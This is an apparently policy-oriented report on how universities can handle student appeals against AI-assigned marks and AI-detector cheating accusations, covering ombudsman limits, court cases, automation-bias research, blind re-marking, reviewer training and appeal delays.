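In England and Wales, section 12 of the Higher Education Act 2004 also prevents the OIA, the student ombudsman, from considering a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment". The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, so a decision does not qualify merely because an academic made it. The OIA cannot decide whether an essay deserves 58 or 62, for example, because that is a matter of academic judgement. It can consider questions of fact, such as whether the marker received the whole essay, and questions of procedure, such as whether the university followed its moderation rules, even if the same complaint also disputes the mark.

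In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson argues that universities could lose the legal protection for academic judgement if they let AI mark students' work. The law protects an expert's opinion, so it applies only if an expert has formed one. Who or what decided the mark is a question of fact, which the OIA can investigate. If a model proposed the mark and a lecturer approved it without reading the essay, there is no expert judgement to protect. The draft scheme that would replace the OIA's current rules appears to strengthen this argument, because it describes academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make.

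Universities usually answer that a lecturer checks every mark and signs it off. Dickinson replies, citing Ofqual's working paper on AI marking, that AI saves no time if a person properly reviews every answer. He argues that a university saves work only when the lecturer does not really rethink the mark, and then the mark is no longer her judgement. This is a good argument against quickly approving marks the software proposes, but a lecturer could instead mark each essay without seeing the software's mark, with the software replacing a second human marker. The university would save the second marker's time, and an expert would still judge every essay.

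A university might also argue that its experts exercised their judgement earlier, when they wrote the mark scheme and tested the software on sample essays. That looks like a weak defence of one student's 58, because those experts judged the system and never considered her essay. The teacher described earlier approved 60 proposed marks at a glance. If that teacher worked at an English university, the student with 48 could point out that nobody had read her essay. This would help her both to claim human intervention under data protection law and to get past the academic judgement bar.

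Even if the OIA accepted Dickinson's argument, it would not mark the essay. It would probably recommend that an academic mark it, and that may be all the student wants.

In case CS072506, the OIA considered a complaint from an MBA student who thought the feedback on their dissertation was too generic to be useful. The student had put the feedback through a detector, which indicated that AI had written part of it. They accused the university of using AI and asked it to reconsider the dissertation and provide more detailed comments. The university replied that its markers had used a standard template, not AI. It added that detectors are unreliable and that it could see no difference in style between the flagged passages and the rest.

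The OIA rejected the complaint. It thought the university had reasonably given more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the work than to the detector. The OIA could not consider the quality of the feedback because that was a matter of academic judgement. The university had followed its procedures, two people had marked the dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

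A student accused by a detector could fairly cite this case and ask her university to be equally sceptical of the software's result in hers. She would still want drafts to support her account. The double marking and the external examiner gave the marker's account some support, although neither proves who wrote the feedback. Dickinson points out that this kind of defence becomes harder to make once a university officially includes AI in its marking. The marker would then have to explain which part of the judgement was her own.

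### From the department to the courts

A student normally has to exhaust one level of appeal before going to the next, though the details vary between countries and universities.

| Level | What it usually considers | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department or original marker | The work and any obvious mistakes | Correct the mark or drop the accusation | Little independence from the first decision |
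| University panel or senior officer | Whatever the university's rules allow, from procedure to a fresh decision | Change or cancel the decision, or order a new hearing | Works for the institution whose decision it reviews |
| Independent body, such as the OIA | Whether the university followed a fair procedure and reached a reasonable decision | Recommend reconsideration, an apology or compensation | Cannot replace academic judgement or set a mark |
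| Court | Whether the decision was lawful, fair and rational | Annul the decision, order a new one or have a record cleared; award damages in some claims | Rarely decides whether the student cheated or what mark she deserves |

The OIA charges students nothing. Universities are not legally bound to follow its recommendations, but they nearly always do, because the OIA can publicise a refusal. The United States has no national equivalent, so Newby and Yang took their cases from their universities to the courts.

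As a dispute moves up these levels, the people deciding it become more independent but consider less of the case. A department can quickly reread an essay. A judge is independent of the university but will usually consider only whether the decision was rational and procedurally fair. If the university also limits its own appeal panel to procedure, usually nobody outside the department considers whether the original decision was right. At least one reviewer inside the university therefore needs the power to make a fresh decision.

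Choosing the wrong body can also waste a student's time and money. Yang paid a filing fee, which he did not get back, to bring a complaint about his records to the Minnesota Office of Administrative Hearings. He argued, among other things, that the university had put false evidence in his disciplinary file. The judge replied that the office had no power to overturn university discipline, that a dispute over the accuracy of his records had to follow a different procedure, and that any claim for damages belonged in the district court.

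His federal case had a similar problem. According to LCW, the judge considered his procedural claims premature because he had not yet used all the remedies available under Minnesota law, and dismissed them but left him free to bring them again. Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that the judge permanently dismissed his separate claim that the expulsion was arbitrary.

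Both students waited more than a year for an answer. Newby's record was cleared nearly 14 months after Lacombe rejected his appeal over a workshop. The Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled almost 13 months after the vice provost upheld Yang's expulsion, and by then Yang had lost his student immigration status because of the expulsion.

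## Whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to leave a wrong mark in place, even if the reviewer is independent and has full power to change it. A related problem is anchoring, in which a first number influences a later judgement, regardless of who or what supplied the number. An institution may reduce automation bias by hiding the fact that a mark came from a machine, but to prevent anchoring it has to hide the mark itself.

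### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

The most direct evidence from education comes from Greece. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 schoolteachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 that was plainly wrong. The researchers randomly told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. The mark was too harsh in one version of the exercise, where four of the five answers were correct and the work deserved 8, and too generous in the other, where only one answer was correct and the work deserved 2. Each teacher saw one case and gave the mark she thought it deserved.

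The researchers measured the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

| Original mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Raw difference | Regression estimate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.20 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
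| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The regression adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county, experience and usual generosity. When the mark was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label (the regression estimate of 0.30 divided by the 1.38 in the colleague's column). The raw means give about 14%. By either measure, the AI label lowered the student's mark by between a fifth and a third of a point out of ten.

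When the mark was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the confidence interval is wide and includes effects in either direction as large as the one for harsh marks. Harsh marks matter more for appeals because students seldom complain that a mark is too high.

Seeing the earlier mark may have affected teachers more than the AI label did. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still left nearly half of the three-mark error in place, even though the exercise told them which answers were right. Hiding the AI label would have gained the student 0.2 or 0.3 of a mark, while hiding the 5 itself might have gained her up to 1.6. The gain from hiding the 5 could be smaller, because no group marked the work without seeing an earlier mark, and some teachers might have given less than 8 anyway. The same researchers registered a follow-up trial, *How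 Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), in which one group sees no AI mark, another sees one, and a third sees one with a short explanation.

### Why teachers may have deferred

After marking, the teachers rated the supposed grader's intent, ability, responsibility and fairness, and how well they understood its reasoning. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect passed through each of these perceptions. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the perceptions overlap and the researchers analysed each one separately. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see harshness as a sign of competence, so they let a strict machine's mark stand. When the machine was generous, teachers' low opinion of it on all five points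 led them to correct it more.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main result. The paper says the AI label raised perceived ability in the harsh case, yet it also reports that teachers rated human graders as more capable in both cases. The gap was smaller in the harsh case, but that does not explain why teachers would defer more to a grader they thought less capable. Teachers also gave their ratings after marking, so a teacher who had left the 5 unchanged may have rated the grader highly to justify that decision.

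The label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou calls this pattern "counterintuitive and concerning". However, the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so a university should not choose reviewers by age or degree.

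The experiment also differs from an appeal. Real essays do not come with each point labelled right or wrong, and the uncertainty could make teachers rely more on the machine or more on their own judgement. Each teacher judged a single case in a survey that typically took seven minutes, so the results cannot show how teachers judge after marking dozens of scripts in a day. No student had appealed, and a reviewer who knows that a student disputes the mark, and has read her reasons, may look harder for a mistake.

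### Distrust of machines that are right

Other experiments have found deference and distrust in the same people. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They set the AI's advice to be right 80% of the time. On the items where it was wrong, the tutors made mistakes 52% of the time without help, 66% when they saw the AI's verdict, and 75% when the verdict came with a written explanation.

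But the tutors also rejected a lot of correct advice. With the AI's help, they got between 70% and 73% of items right. The members of the public followed the advice more consistently and got between 74% and 77%. Anyone who had accepted every AI verdict would have got 80%.

Explanations did similar harm in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). When the AI was wrong, raters were significantly less accurate if they saw its verdict together with its evidence and reasoning. Seeing the verdict alone, or evidence without a verdict, caused smaller falls in accuracy that were not statistically significant. A reviewer should therefore not read the machine's comments on an essay before marking it.

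In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced correct advice. When an AI is usually right, most overrides will replace correct advice unless people are very good at spotting its mistakes. The share of mistaken overrides should be lower in appeals, because appealed marks are more likely than others to be wrong.

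In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had people identify a military target, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The 236 West Point military cadets were better at judging when to trust an algorithm than members of the public of similar age and education. Identifying targets is very different from marking essays, but blind marking also has people make their own judgment before they see another. Having committed to an answer, people may be hard to talk out of it, even when they are wrong.

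The best evidence that professionals can avoid being swayed by an algorithm's score comes from a field experiment at a selective American university. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two equally good models to predict admission and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applicants. The models disagreed about 73% of the applicants. In those cases, applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher score, but the difference was not statistically significant.

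This result is encouraging, but it does not rule out a real effect. About 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the margin of error allows an increase of about one percentage point, a quarter of that rate. The officers also considered essays, recommendation letters and the university's own priorities, and they used the score mainly to decide which applications to look at early. A reviewer who sees a mark of 5 out of 10, by contrast, has already been given an answer to the exact question she has to decide.

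### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021) argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms have two flaws. People mostly cannot do the oversight that the policies expect. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can point to the human in the process instead of fixing the software. The public gets a false sense of security, and vendors and agencies can blame whoever approved the output. Green thinks that a right to later human review is also weak protection.

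He wants to move the burden from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review both, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval.

A European Commission experiment supports his first point. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 staff in banking and human resources to choose between applicants. Some received advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the researchers told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. These participants followed the AI's advice as often as others followed advice from an AI that ignored both characteristics.

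One reply to Green is that staff do sometimes correct algorithms in real jobs. Lee and colleagues cite a study of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of possible harm to investigate. Their judgement reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. But the same review cites Kentucky judges who departed from an algorithm's recommended bail terms more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Discretion can make an algorithm's results fairer or less fair, which is why Green wants evidence for each human oversight arrangement.

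Another reply is that institutions can design oversight better. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a framework that starts from the particular task, its risks and how much the system does by itself. Green would probably agree with part of this, because he sees promise in having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

His demand for evidence is harder to meet in marking than in, say, medicine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that if people dispute what the right outcome was, it is difficult to tell whether the machine unduly influenced the overseer. This problem arises with essays because nobody can look up an essay's true mark. But an exam board could give the same essays to two groups of examiners, show the machine's marks to only one group, and compare the results. The difference would measure the machine's influence without anyone knowing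 the right marks.

Green's argument still leaves a need for appeals, because even software that passed a careful public review would give some students the wrong mark, and they would need a person to correct it. But the argument means that a university should not cite its appeal procedure to justify using marking software that it has never properly tested.

### Ofqual's comparison of marking arrangements

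In her working paper for Ofqual, Williamson compares five ways of combining human and AI marking. The last column of this table applies her comparison to appeals.

| Arrangement | Williamson's main observations | What it means for an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks everything and a person checks a sample | No agreement on how much evidence of accuracy is enough; one bad mark may mean that people have to re-mark everything | The reviewer may be the first person to read the work |
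| AI marks and a person reviews every mark | Saves no work; the person may anchor on the AI's mark or approve it uncritically | Someone has already agreed with the machine, perhaps too readily |
| AI and a person mark in parallel, and large differences trigger a review | Avoids anchoring; whoever settles a difference must be able to weigh both marks | A good model for the appeal itself |
| AI marks most answers and people mark the ones it is likely to get wrong | Students are in effect marked by slightly different criteria | The reviewer may be the first person to read the work |
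| AI marks some skills and a person marks others | May credit the same point twice | The reviewer should re-mark the whole answer |

The person in the second arrangement may add little, although it looks the safest because a person sees every mark. Parallel marking needs as many human readings but produces a second opinion uninfluenced by the first.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose an essay deserves *t* marks, the machine's mark is wrong by *m*, and the reviewer's own judgement is wrong by *e*. If she sees the machine's mark first, she moves a share *a* of the way towards it. Her mark is then

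*t* + (1 − *a*)*e* + *am*

and it differs from the machine's by (1 − *a*)(*e* − *m*). Anchoring therefore passes on part of the machine's error and also shrinks the disagreement that might have revealed it.

In the Greek experiment, the harsh mark was three points too low, and teachers who thought it came from an AI gave marks about 1.6 points below the fair mark on average, so *a* was roughly 0.53. Suppose an institution sends a script to a second person whenever the reviewer's mark differs from the machine's by at least two points. If the machine's mark were three points too low, an accurate reviewer marking blind would trigger this check. A reviewer who had seen the machine's mark and moved as far towards it as the average teacher did would differ from it by only 1.4 points, so the script would not get a second review and the error would be missed.

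The model also provides the best argument against blind marking. Anchoring reduces the reviewer's own error, *e*, so if the machine is more accurate than she is, seeing its mark makes hers more accurate. This argument is weaker for appealed marks, which are more likely than others to be too harsh, but it is still a reason to show the reviewer the machine's mark after she has recorded her own.

### A blind re-mark, step by step

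*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance on AI into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Blind re-marking belongs with the former. In an appeal against an automated mark it could work like this:

1. An administrator gives the reviewer the student's work and the mark scheme, but not the machine's mark, its comments or the grade the student needs.
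2. The reviewer marks every part and records her marks so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.
3. She then sees the machine's marks. She may change her own only to correct a specific slip, such as a page she overlooked, and has to write down what it was.
4. If the totals still differ by more than a set tolerance, a second person marks the work blind. That person then sees both earlier marks, without being told which came from the machine, and decides.
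5. If the difference is within the tolerance, the reviewer's mark stands.

The reviewer should not settle a large difference between her mark and the machine's herself. According to research summarised in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement, so she may dismiss the machine's mark when her own is seriously wrong.

Removing the labels in step 4 prevents the second person from favouring a mark because of its source. In *Human or AI?* (2025), teachers saw three anonymous scores for each of ten pieces of student work. They preferred the teaching assistant's score for six pieces and the AI's for four. They never preferred the third score, a hybrid of the two, which is weak evidence against settling disputes by choosing a mark halfway between the two.

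If an institution adds another AI model as a check, that model should also mark blind. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), researchers asked language models to grade an answer and showed them a random number presented as an earlier score. They found that these false scores made the models' grading less independent.

### How large a difference is too large

The tolerance has to depend on the subject. In handwritten university exams, *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between AI and human totals. The AI still gave 0.68 marks more on average, which is possible because two sets of marks can rise and fall together while one stays slightly higher. An institution that knows about such a bias should subtract it before comparing the marks. Otherwise, when a machine that usually marks high gives a student a lower mark than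 it normally would, the difference from the human mark could look small.

Human markers can agree much less on essays. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) examined 55 physics essays. Human markers barely agreed on which were better, with an average correlation of 0.05 between their rankings, and their marks differed by almost seven on average. With a tolerance of two marks, nearly every appeal would go to a second person, whose opinion would be no more reliable than the first. A blind re-mark cannot fix an assessment like that, so the university needs a clearer mark scheme or a different task.

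The tolerance may also need to vary along the scale. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports a test of three leading models, current in April 2026, on 761 psychology essays. The models pulled marks towards the middle. Every model gave several marks fewer to essays that human examiners had marked at 75, while essays marked at 50 received several more. A tolerance wide enough to ignore this pattern would also hide real mistakes in the marks of the best students, who have the most to gain from appealing against such a machine.

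### Blind review of a cheating accusation

A reviewer cannot be completely blind in a misconduct case, because she knows from the accusation that someone or something found the essay suspicious. She can still read the drafts, notes and references and record her findings before she sees the detector's score. She should not rely on guessing from the style whether AI wrote the essay, since the admissions staff whom Isley and colleagues tested were not very good at that. If she finds nothing wrong and then learns that the score was 98%, she has to explain in writing why the score outweighs the evidence she read.

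### What blind re-marking costs

Blind re-marking means paying people to mark, which institutions buy marking software to avoid, but only appealed scripts need it. If 3% of 10,000 scripts are appealed, 300 need a re-mark. The following figures assume that each reading takes 15 minutes and that a fifth of the re-marks go to a second person.

| Scripts re-marked | First blind reading | Second person | Total hours | Cost at £30 an hour |
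|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 60 | 90 | £2,700 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | £9,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | £90,000 |

The cost in the first row works out at 27p per script across all 10,000 scripts. Even if easier filing more than tripled the number of appeals, the institution would still save nine-tenths of the cost of having people mark everything. The saving depends on nobody re-marking the other 9,700 scripts, so a student who was marked too harshly but did not appeal does not benefit.

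Most of the £2,700 would also be spent without blind marking, because a reviewer who sees the machine's mark still has to read the essay to do the job properly. If having a mark to start from cut her time from fifteen minutes to ten, marking blind would add 25 hours to the 300 first readings. That is £750, or £2.50 per appeal.

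## Training and testing reviewers

Even in a blind re-mark, the reviewer eventually has to decide whether the machine's mark reveals a mistake in her own. In a misconduct case, she also has to decide how much weight to give a detector's score. Good lecturers and examiners may never have had to make these judgements, so an institution has to train its reviewers to make them and then test whether they can.

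### What a reviewer has to be able to do

Reviewers should be able to explain what the system measures and where it fails. For a detector, this includes what its percentage means and how long a text must be for the score to be usable. They should also be able to estimate from the error rate how many flags are false. They then have to weigh the score against the drafts, the references and the student's account.

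Disability and language can explain an output that looks suspicious. A screen reader or a medical break may have set off a proctoring alert, and a flagged paragraph may have passed through a translation tool that the course allows. The reviewer has to know when to ask about such explanations, though she doesn't have to diagnose anyone. She also has to answer the student's points in her written reasons, which some of the universities in the OIA's cases failed to do. She needs to know how to override the output, including who corrects the record and whom to tell if the software seems faulty.

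### What institutions ask for now

NCFE and City & Guilds, two British awarding bodies, have each published a guide called *Using AI with confidence*, with nearly the same text. The guides, written for schools and colleges that mark their own students' work, require training in the "ethical and effective use" of AI systems for marking. *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025), which sets rules for a pilot year at the London School of Economics, only encourages staff to learn about the limits of AI tools.

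The last column of this table suggests an exercise for each ability.

| Ability | NCFE and City & Guilds | LSE | Possible exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the system measures and where it fails | List typical errors, such as overlooking part of the mark scheme | Warns of incorrect and simplified outputs | Find the fault in a report on an essay too short for the detector |
| Read a score and its error rate | Not covered | Not covered; staff should not use generative AI as a detector | Estimate how many of 100 flags are false |
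| Weigh other evidence | Assessors must review every submission in full | Staff should normally read the work first themselves | Decide a case in which good drafts conflict with a high score |
| Recognise disability and language effects | Monitoring for bias, in general terms | Mentions bias in general terms | Judge whether a permitted translation tool could explain a flag |
| Write reasons | Suggest recording how the assessor checked the output | Staff must tell students how they used AI | Write a decision that answers each of the student's points |
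| Override the output | Require guidance on disagreements and where to escalate them | Leaves all marks to staff | Overturn a wrong mark and get the record corrected |

All three documents mainly cover marking work the first time, not deciding appeals. None sets a syllabus, a minimum number of hours or a test, so a college could probably satisfy the awarding bodies with a short talk.

### Warnings and courses

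*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of older research, concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is too pessimistic if it means the bias cannot be reduced, but several experiments, most from outside education, support the doubts about instructions.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly students, to pick the best five of ten job applicants using a dashboard that contained deliberate errors. Some participants first read a warning that such systems make mistakes. In the first of two tasks, this group opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the control group. They rated their own decisions more highly but did not choose significantly better applicants. The task was easy, with every group averaging more than four correct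 choices out of five, so a benefit would have been hard to detect. Still, a warning could do harm if it makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

Another group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it, but they did not check more or make better choices. The two awarding bodies' guides stress that assessors remain fully accountable for marks, but this result suggests that the reminder alone may have little effect.

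Warnings can also make people reject good advice. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly gave 36 Estonian school students either a text about ChatGPT's workings and limits or a brief general introduction. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Those who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, against 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct suggestions, against 19% in the other group. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports a similar problem in image-classification experiments, where urging people to be sceptical tended to worsen their performance.

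Explaining automation bias to reviewers may work better than only prompting them to verify the system. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study in which people who learned about the bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it. Two-person crews in the study were as prone to the bias as individuals, so adding a second reviewer who sees the same output may not help much.

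Wrong automated advice can still have a large effect on people's decisions after a long training course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six invented cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which about 70% consulted, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose advice contained errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received error-free advice. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

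Reviewers need training even if they have professional experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In education, Chen and colleagues tested members of the public and trained tutors. On items where the AI gave a wrong verdict, the members of the public were wrong 76% of the time, only about ten percentage points more often than the tutors. A university should therefore not excuse senior academics from the training.

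### Practising on the machine's mistakes

The best evidence for practice comes from a simulated control room. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to run a spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of ten faults during training.

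In the test that followed, the aid missed a fault after detecting nine in a row. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% and 18% overlooked it. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. In an appeals office, the error a reviewer overlooked before learning this would harm a student.

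The benefit did not extend to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test the aid gave a false diagnosis, and about 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information they needed to prove it wrong. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had met false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. The main experiment's analysis included only 23 people, so its percentages are imprecise. But if appeals work the same way, a reviewer who has practised only on false cheating flags may still miss a low mark caused by a skipped page. Training should include every kind of error the software is known to make.

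Practice has also helped people question AI answers in a school, although the participants were pupils rather than reviewers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop in France, where 13- to 15-year-olds predicted whether a prompt would work, judged the AI's answer and revised the prompt if necessary. On different tasks two days later, they followed up a vague prompt with another question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for pupils who had not attended. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test, so the workshop may not explain all of the difference.

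None of these experiments trained teachers to check an AI's marks. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helps explain the West Point cadets' better judgement, but they did not test a course, and a military academy also selects its students. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (August 2026), the researchers who ran the Greek marking experiment are developing a programme for teachers. One of them, Rigissa Megalokonomou, thinks teachers need to see specifically how and when their judgement is likely to fail.

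Reviewers need training examples with marks that people agreed on without the machine. Vicente et al. (2025) had people learn to classify simulated tissue samples with an AI that was consistently wrong about one type. When they later worked without the AI, they still made more mistakes on that type than people who had learned without it. A new reviewer who learns the mark scheme from machine-marked essays could pick up the machine's errors in the same way.

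Trained people may also benefit from help when they make a decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. Some saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. An appeals file could similarly show the detector's error rate on texts of that length and type next to its score.

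### Planted cases

Exam boards in England already test their markers during live marking. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes how senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree on the right mark for each. The board mixes these "seeds" at random into an examiner's work without identifying them. Senior examiners also agree how far an examiner's mark may differ from theirs (Ofqual, 2018).

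An appeals office could borrow the method by planting decisions that it knows are wrong and recording how many each reviewer overturns. For appeals against marks, it needs essays that the software has marked much too low or too high, and on whose marks senior markers agree when working blind. For appeals against accusations of AI use, it needs essays of known authorship, such as those that students wrote under supervision but the detector still flags. The office would have to invent the appeal letters and drafts, and it should tell reviewers that some cases are planted but not which ones.

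Some of the planted decisions must be correct, because a reviewer who overturns everything catches every error. The Estonian experiment shows that teaching people to doubt a machine can lead them to overturn more of its decisions. Suppose a reviewer receives 20 wrong decisions and 20 right ones. If she overturns 16 of the wrong ones and 3 of the right ones, her catch rate is 80% and her rate of mistaken overrides is 15%. At the 15 minutes per case and £30 an hour assumed earlier, this 40-case test takes ten hours and costs £300 per reviewer.

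### What 16 out of 20 tells you

The 20 wrong decisions are only a sample of the errors a reviewer might meet. If *p* is the share she caught and *n* the number of wrong decisions, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from 58% to 92%.

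| Wrong decisions caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

The interval for a colleague who catches 12 of 20 overlaps widely with the interval for the reviewer who caught 16. Two reviewers with the same true catch rate of 80% would differ by four or more cases about one time in six. An institution should therefore not use a test of this size to rank its reviewers or decide promotions.

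Small tests can still reveal serious problems. A reviewer who catches only 6 of 20 errors probably misses about half of all errors or more, and should not decide appeals until she has retrained. The institution can also combine results to estimate the office's overall rate. If ten reviewers catch 160 of 200 errors between them, the estimate is fairly precise, although the interval around it is too narrow if all ten received the same 20 cases. The missed errors may also show a pattern, for example if most of them involve students writing in a second language.

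Exam boards can test examiners continuously because each examiner marks so many scripts. In Janison's assessment software, a board can plant one test script, called a seed, for every ten scripts. At that rate, a reviewer who decides 50 appeals a year would see only five planted cases, and getting four of them right would give the institution very little evidence of her accuracy. Institutions therefore have to do most of the testing before reviewers start deciding appeals.

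### How often to retrain

Bahner and colleagues tested people on the day of their training, and Clerc and colleagues tested them two days after it, so neither experiment shows how long the benefit lasts. Cambridge International requires every examiner to pass a marking exercise for every component in every exam series, according to its *Producing assessments*. A reasonable equivalent for appeals would be a refresher and a test each year, just before the busiest period. Kupfer and colleagues also recommend regular reminders, because people trust a system more when it has run for a long time without an obvious error.

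A new version of the software or a new threshold should trigger retraining sooner, because the White House wanted training to keep up with the system. So should a new type of assignment, a long break from reviewing, or an ombudsman's finding that a reviewer ignored evidence.

One missed planted case should not be enough to suspend a reviewer. A reviewer who catches 80% of planted cases on average has about a two-in-three chance of missing at least one out of five. Janison's software can send a second planted case after a failure, which is sensible because the same reviewer would miss two in a row only 4% of the time. At the Welsh exam board WJEC, an examiner who has been stopped discusses the problem with a senior colleague and marks further items before returning. Ofqual notes that boards may also check and correct the examiner's earlier marking. For appeals, this would mean re-examining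 those the suspended reviewer had recently rejected.

### Time and authority

Training doesn't help reviewers who lack the time to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. An appeals form creates the same problem if it requires a page of reasons to overturn a decision but only a tick to uphold it. Upholding and overturning a decision should take about the same amount of work.

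Extra time does not guarantee a better decision either. In the Estonian experiment, students who thought for longer about suggestions rejected more of them, whether the suggestions were correct or wrong. Reviewers need both time to check the evidence and the skill to interpret it.

A course also cannot give a reviewer the power to change a mark, or protect her from a manager who dislikes having decisions overturned. A lesson in automation bias would not have helped the hospital doctors who were afraid to override their software. If a reviewer catches most of the planted errors but almost never overturns a real decision, the institution should ask her privately what happens when she overturns one.

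## Staffing, time limits and upkeep

A reviewer can reach the right decision too late for it to help. If an accusation blocks a student's graduation in July and she misses out on a job in September as a result, a university that clears her in November can restore her mark, but it can't get the job back for her.

### The Australian Catholic University case

In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Bergin (2025) reported for Australia's ABC that the Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024. About 90% of them concerned AI, according to internal documents.

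One of the accused students, 22-year-old Madeleine, was on her final nursing placement and applying for graduate jobs when ACU emailed her, alleging that she had used AI in an assignment. It asked her to explain in writing why this might have happened. While ACU investigated, her transcript read "results withheld". ACU took six months to clear her, and she did not get a graduate position, which she said most nursing employers require. She is convinced that the incomplete transcript was partly why. Nobody has confirmed this with the employers, but it is plausible, because a hospital choosing between applicants has little reason to wait for one.

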